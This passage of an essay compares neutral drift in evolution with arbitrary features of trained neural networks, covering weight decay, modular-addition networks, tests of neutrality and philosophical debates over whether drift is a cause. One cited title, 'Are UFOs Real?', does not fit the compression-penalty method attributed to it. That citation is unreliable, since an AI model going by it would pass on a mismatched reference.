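A network's wiring also affects how its features are organised. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse connections of a bred network, randomised the remaining weights, and trained it by gradient descent. Many of the resulting features were symmetrical. They also improved the organisation of ordinary networks by removing neurons that closely resembled others. Training methods that reached a lower loss gave better results.

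This last finding casts doubt on whether the two skull networks have equal loss. The bred network defines the target, so its error is exactly zero, while the trained network's error is extremely close to zero. The orderly solution is therefore slightly better even in loss, which is what training minimises. Do and colleagues think that gradient descent misses it because it gets stuck in local minima, where every small step increases the loss. If so, the trained network's disorder is neither neutral nor beneficial.

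Researchers can also change the loss so that it distinguishes between solutions that were previously equal. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network to compress the internal activity of the first, and penalised the first when its activity was hard to compress. A network trained with this penalty produced a nearly identical butterfly with much more regular internals. On division modulo 97, the fastest version of the method took about a twelfth as many training steps as weight decay alone before the network could solve new problems.

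Internal differences can also affect later training. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly retrained networks on part of a picture, first towards a variation and then back to the original, and measured the damage to the rest of the picture. Bred networks forgot substantially less than trained ones with the same output, as long as the variation suited their internal organisation. This advantage could not have influenced the original training, but it would matter if the task changed. Lehman and Stanley also co-wrote the skull and butterfly studies, so tests by other groups would be useful.

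### The cost of useless parts

Weight decay penalizes large weights, even when they do not affect the loss. In the main run of Nanda and colleagues, weight decay shrank every weight by 0.1 per cent at each step. At that rate, a weight that the gradient does not maintain would halve about every 700 steps.

Nanda and colleagues call steps 9,400 to 14,000 of that run the clean-up phase. When it began, the network could already add with waves, but it still contained the parts it had used to memorise the training sums. During this phase, the sum of the squared weights fell sharply and the loss on new sums suddenly dropped. Over those 4,600 steps, weight decay alone would shrink a weight to 1 per cent of its size, and a signal passing through three such weights would shrink to a millionth of its former strength.

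The two methods gave about the same training loss, but they were not neutral alternatives, because the waves needed less weight. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which studies similar networks on other mathematical operations, describes how scaling up a working circuit lowers the loss a little more but increases the weights. Weight decay therefore favours the circuit that reaches a given loss with the least weight.

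If weight decay drives the change, its strength should determine how fast the change happens. *Omnigrok* (2022) predicted that the time until a network generalises is inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay, and tested this on the same kind of transformer, trained to add. Very strong decay disrupted training, while networks with very weak decay generalised sooner than predicted. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) also found that networks kept memorising with too little decay and collapsed with too much. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not learn to add new numbers without weight decay or some other regularisation, but Sheppard and colleagues cite networks that generalised without decay.

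Useless DNA is also a burden, because cells use energy and materials to copy it. Suppose a useless stretch of DNA lowers fitness by one part in a million. By Kimura's formula, it is 98 per cent as likely as a neutral variant to reach fixation when the effective population size is 10,000, but it has practically no chance when that size is 100 million. This may help explain why bacteria have compact genomes while many animals carry large amounts of DNA with no known function, though mutation also tends to delete DNA in bacteria.

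Weight decay has no such threshold. Weaker decay only delays the removal of a useless part, so the part can survive if training is short. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.0005, which are ordinary values in image recognition, an unused weight takes about 14,000 steps to halve.

Weight decay does not favour one frequency over another in the networks trained on modular addition. Changing the frequency by relabelling the numbers only reorders the weights, so the sum of their squares stays the same.

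### A test of neutrality

To test whether a feature is neutral, researchers need another version of the network to compare with the original. For the adding network, relabelling the clock provides 55 such versions, all with equally large weights. The original has already adapted to its particular training sums, so the relabelled versions would need further training on those sums before the comparison.

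Most features have no exact substitute, so researchers would have to remove the feature, keep it from coming back, and retrain the rest of the network. They would also retrain an intact copy for the same number of steps, then compare the two networks on training loss plus the weight penalty. Under ordinary weight decay, that penalty is half the decay strength times the sum of the squared weights.

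Small differences in loss are hard to detect by comparing training runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-weight language model five times, and the final loss had a standard deviation of about 0.008. With that much variation, researchers would need about 500 runs with a feature and 500 without it to detect a difference of 0.001 at two standard errors. Finding no difference in a few runs is therefore weak evidence of neutrality.

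Training can respond to much smaller differences than researchers can measure. Suppose that the average loss has a slope g in some direction, and that the slopes on single examples scatter around g with standard deviation σ. After T steps with batches of B examples and a learning rate of η, the average slope has moved the weights by ηgT, while noise has typically moved them by ησ√(T/B). The slope has the larger effect when

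g > σ/√(BT)

BT, the total number of examples processed, plays a role like that of population size in the drift barrier. After a million examples, a slope of a thousandth of σ is enough to matter. This estimate assumes independent batches and a constant slope. Without minibatch noise, as in Nanda and colleagues' run, any slope can matter eventually.

However, a slope only compares neighbouring weight settings. If two solutions lie in separate regions, as the groups of BERT copies do, a difference in their final losses may not affect which one training reaches. Two frequencies of an adding network could also be equal in the finished network even though one had an advantage early in training. The same swap therefore needs repeating on checkpoints from before the outcome was settled.

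A quicker method is to remove one part from the finished network and measure the damage without retraining, but the result can mislead. Removing a useful part can do little damage because other parts compensate, as in the language models with backup heads. The damage can also be large even when the part is arbitrary, because the rest of the network has adapted to it, as with the five frequencies.

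The result also depends on what researchers measure and what they put in place of the missing part. In the network Nanda and colleagues studied, one connection lets information bypass a layer of neurons. Removing it left the accuracy unchanged but increased the loss threefold to fourfold. The loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ when they replaced the connection's output with zero, and to 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ when they replaced it with its average.

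A feature found in one network may not appear in the next. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reports 146 internal features with statistically significant effects, but the strongest ranked first in only one of five runs with different seeds. The tools for finding features also give different results from run to run. Paulo and Belrose measured an overlap of only about 30 per cent between features extracted from identical data with different seeds. Researchers would therefore have to repeat both the training and the search for features before concluding that a feature is neutral in general.

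## What an appeal to chance explains

Even if a feature passes every test of neutrality, it is unclear what saying that it arose by chance explains. A biologist who attributes a trait to drift may be explaining a particular outcome, such as why all the snails on one island are yellow, or the spread of outcomes, such as why snails on similar islands have different colours. Or the biologist may mean only that selection did not favour yellow.

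Matthen, in *Drift and "Statistically Abstractive Explanation"*, notes that biologists appeal to chance in two different situations. Sometimes a variant spreads against the odds, as when light moths replace dark ones in a dark forest even though birds see the light ones more easily. At other times the variants are equally fit, as in Kimura's theory, and no result is more surprising than another. The frequencies that a network uses to do addition resemble the equally fit variants.

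### A cause or a summary

Philosophers disagree about whether drift causes anything. Millstein holds that it is a physical process that acts on populations. *Manipulation and the Causes of Evolution* (Reisman and Forber, 2005) defends this view with a general test, which says that A is a cause of B if a controlled change in A systematically changes B. Reisman and Forber apply the test to a fruit fly experiment that Theodosius Dobzhansky and Olga Pavlovsky published in 1957. Some populations started from about 4,000 flies and others from 20. The populations with few founders ended up differing more from one another, and Reisman and Forber argue in *Can There Be Stochastic Evolutionary Causes?* (2007) that drift caused the extra variation.

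The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that the experiment changed the number of founders, which is not a process. In 2015, Hayley Clatterbuck suggested a better manipulation: letting a few individuals have a very large share of the offspring. This changes the odds for a neutral variant even though the population stays the same size.

Walsh, Lewens and Ariew, who defended the outcome view, regard drift as a statistical summary of many births and deaths, each with its own causes. Matthen and Ariew (2002) support this view in *Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection* by comparing two results of tossing a fair coin four times. Two heads is six times as likely as four heads, but the same coin and way of tossing explain both, and nothing extra happened in the run of four heads. Likewise, if one variant becomes fixed in one population and its rival becomes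 fixed in a similar one, the same conditions may explain both results.

Matthen and Ariew argue that we cannot separate selection from drift by sorting individual deaths by cause, for example by counting an animal with poor eyesight that falls off a cliff towards selection and one with good eyesight that dies in a lightning strike towards drift. They think this confuses facts about groups with facts about individuals. Good eyesight may lengthen lives on average, but there is generally no answer to how many years of one animal's long life came from its eyesight and how many from luck. For the same reason, they think it makes sense to say that human hairlessness probably arose in a small population, but not to ask how much chance contributed to it.

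Matthen adds that drift would be a very odd force. Suppose that a parasite wipes out five of ten plant species, although all the plants are equally vulnerable. If we count millions of individual plants, drift should be weak and the result is astonishing, but if we count ten species, drift should be strong and the result is ordinary. A real force should not depend on how we count the same event. This argument is less convincing than the one about coins, because the plants did not die independently. The parasite killed whole species at a time, so there were only about ten independent events however we describe them.

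The two sides also agree that nobody can divide a result of six heads in ten tosses into a part due to the coin's fairness and a part due to the number of tosses. The philosopher Elliott Sober accepts this even though he calls drift a force.

### Ten runs, ten sets of frequencies

Suppose ten training runs of the adding network, each with a different seed, end with ten different sets of frequencies. On the causal view, the counterpart of drift is the random draw of the starting weights, which is not biased toward any frequency. Changing how much the starting weights vary between runs should therefore change how much the results vary. Ding and colleagues found that frequencies that start strong usually survive, so ten runs from the same starting embedding should end with more similar sets than ten runs from different embeddings. If they do, the randomness of the starting weights is a cause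 of the variation in results, as the number of founders was in the fly experiment.

After the draw, however, the frequencies compete, which is more like selection. Chance and selection can both act on the same trait. Maxime Lamotte studied more than 900 populations of the land snail *Cepaea nemoralis* and concluded in 1959 that camouflage favoured certain colours, while chance determined which colours the founders of a new population carried.

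On the statistical view, each run's result is explained by its starting weights, its training sums and the steps that followed. One network may have kept frequency 14 because that frequency started strong, and another may have kept frequency 40 because that frequency grew quickly. Once all ten runs have been explained this way, chance is not a further cause of any result, and to appeal to it is only to describe how the ten results are distributed.

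No experiment on the ten runs would settle this dispute, because the two views predict the same results. On either view, the random draw can explain why the runs differ, but not why one network has frequency 14 rather than 15, because the same kind of draw could just as easily have led to 15.

### Three uses of neutral theory

Biologists use neutral theory as a null hypothesis, as a positive explanation and as a warning against inventing functions. Each use requires different evidence.

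A null hypothesis needs a prediction that could fail. The prediction that ten runs will end with ten different sets of frequencies is a poor one, because it would usually come true even if training strongly favoured some frequencies. The table assumes that each network keeps four frequencies and that training chooses them at random from the frequencies it ever keeps.

| Frequencies that training ever keeps | Chance that all ten sets differ | Shared frequencies, added over all 45 pairs of networks |
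|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 99.99% | 13 on average |
| 20 | 99% | 36 on average |
| 10 | 80% | 72 on average |

The overlaps between the sets are much more informative than the fact that the sets differ. A total overlap of 72 would be strong evidence against the neutral hypothesis. A total of 13 would be consistent with the hypothesis but would not prove it, because a mild preference for some frequencies could produce a similar number.

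A positive explanation needs a pattern that drift predicts and rival explanations do not. Lamotte found one in snails, whose colours varied more among small populations than among large ones. Biased mutation can provide another. Suppose variant A is slightly fitter than variant B, with s = 0.0001, but mutations from A to B are three times as common as those from B to A. With this bias included, Sella and Hirsh's formula predicts that a population of 1,000 spends half as much time with A as with B, while a population of 10,000 spends 18 times as much. If the less fit variant is common only in small populations, mutation and drift explain why. For networks, Hoy and colleagues' measurements come closest to this kind of evidence, since the weights moved almost exactly as far as predicted by a random walk with their number of copies.

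A warning against assuming that a feature is beneficial needs the least evidence, because it only requires that the feature could have arisen without a benefit. In *The Frailty of Adaptive Hypotheses for the Origins of Organismal Complexity* (2007), Michael Lynch argued that much of the complexity of genomes could have arisen through mutation and drift in small populations. Complexity alone is therefore not evidence of a benefit. Finding five frequencies in a network trained to add does not show that five is the best number, since Nanda and colleagues' set-up also produced a network that used three and did slightly better.

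Failing to find a function for a feature is a reason not to assume it has one, but it does not show that drift produced the feature. The feature may have a benefit that is too small to measure or that existed only early in training. Minibatch noise may also have pushed every run in the same direction, in which case the feature has no benefit but did not arise by chance. Using "drift" to mean only that selection was absent hides these differences.

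Biologists have also made the opposite mistake. In 1947 Ronald Fisher and E. B. Ford argued that yearly changes in a population of scarlet tiger moths were too large for drift to explain, and concluded that selection was responsible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Sewall Wright replied that disproving drift does not prove selection. He also noted that Fisher and Ford had no population counts for the years with significant changes. If there were few moths in those years, drift could have caused the changes.

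### Replaying a training run

Researchers can rerun a network's training, which biologists cannot do with the history of a species. The same seed, data order and code produce the same network if the hardware also rounds every calculation the same way. Researchers could in principle record every event that led to frequency 14, which raises the question of whether chance still explains anything.

There is a good case that an appeal to chance does not explain why one particular network turned out as it did. The philosopher Carl Hempel required a statistical explanation to include every factor that changes the probability. To adapt Matthen's example, suppose that 4 per cent of Toronto's residents catch influenza, but 6 per cent of those with desk jobs do. The 4 per cent figure is then an incomplete explanation of why a particular desk worker caught it. Similarly, if a network keeps four of 56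 frequencies, each has a 7 per cent chance of surviving, but that figure is incomplete because a frequency that starts strong has a higher chance. Growth in the first few steps changes the chance again. Once we include the whole history, the probability of the outcome is 1, and an appeal to chance adds nothing to the explanation.

A complete history of one training run cannot explain why runs with other seeds end differently, or why they do so in certain proportions. Matthen argues that chance belongs to theories that deliberately leave out some causes, so it can be useful even when every event has a complete cause. A tossed coin's speed and time in the air determine how it lands. But the speeds that give heads alternate with those that give tails in very thin bands, so any realistic range of speeds contains about as many of one as of the other. Michael Strevens calls this property microconstancy.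 It explains why about half of all tosses land heads, which the exact history of a single toss cannot do.

Training may have a similar property. Kwok and colleagues showed that changing a single starting weight can send an image network to a different region, although they did not study frequencies. For the adding network, the relabelling argument gives reason to expect every frequency to win about equally often over many seeds. This could be true even if each seed leads to exactly one result.

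Matthen concludes that the uncertainty lies "not in the events but in the theoretician". This is right about a single run, but the probabilities don't depend only on the theoretician. Frequencies 14 and 15 are equally likely because of the symmetry of the task and the way the computer draws the starting weights, neither of which depends on what researchers know or choose to ignore.

Replaying the same seed ten times adds no evidence about these probabilities, because every run gives the same result. Replaying it with one deliberate change is much more useful. If researchers weaken frequency 14 at the start, keep everything else the same and find that 14 no longer survives, they have learned something about why that particular network had it.

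### A precedent from neuroscience

Neuroscientists face a similar choice when they explain neural codes, the ways neurons represent information. Kim (2022), in *Evolution as Explanation*, objects to explaining these codes only by their efficiency. In 1961 Horace Barlow proposed that the senses represent an animal's natural surroundings efficiently, perhaps with as few nerve impulses as possible. Forty years later he decided that this had overemphasized compression and that redundancy was important too, but he still credited natural selection with the result. Kim argues that such an explanation cannot fail, because if a code does not suit one goal, researchers can propose another or assume they will discover the goal later.

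Kim admits that historical explanations are also unfalsifiable, because any feature can be described as the result of earlier events. Kim therefore wants neuroscientists to use both kinds of explanation, and proposes a rule for when to consider drift. It should matter more in species with small effective populations, and more for genes and the properties of single cells than for behaviour, which selection acts on more directly.

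Kim's clearest example is a small group of neurons that controls the rhythm of a lobster's foregut. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit, and about 20 per cent produced similar rhythms despite very different settings. Kim suggests the settings are free to drift as long as the rhythm stays the same. The simulations show there is room for drift, but not that drift produced the settings in real lobsters. A lobster's neurons might instead adjust themselves during its life until the rhythm is right.

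The vertebrate eye is a weaker example. Light must pass through several layers of neurons before it reaches the light-sensitive cells, and there is a blind spot where the nerve leaves the eye. The main eyes of spiders avoid both problems. Kim suspects that drift contributed to the vertebrate design, partly because vertebrates have smaller effective populations than invertebrates. But vertebrates inherited this arrangement from a common ancestor, so it is a single case, with no spread of outcomes to compare with a prediction.

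Both kinds of explanation are easier to test in trained networks. Researchers know the loss that training minimises, which limits the goals they can propose. They can still suggest hidden goals, such as minimising the entropic loss, or benefits that disappeared before training ended. They can also repeat a run with one change, which lets them disprove a specific historical explanation, such as the claim that a network uses a frequency because it was strong at the start. They still cannot disprove the claim that a feature is an accident of history if it names no specific cause.
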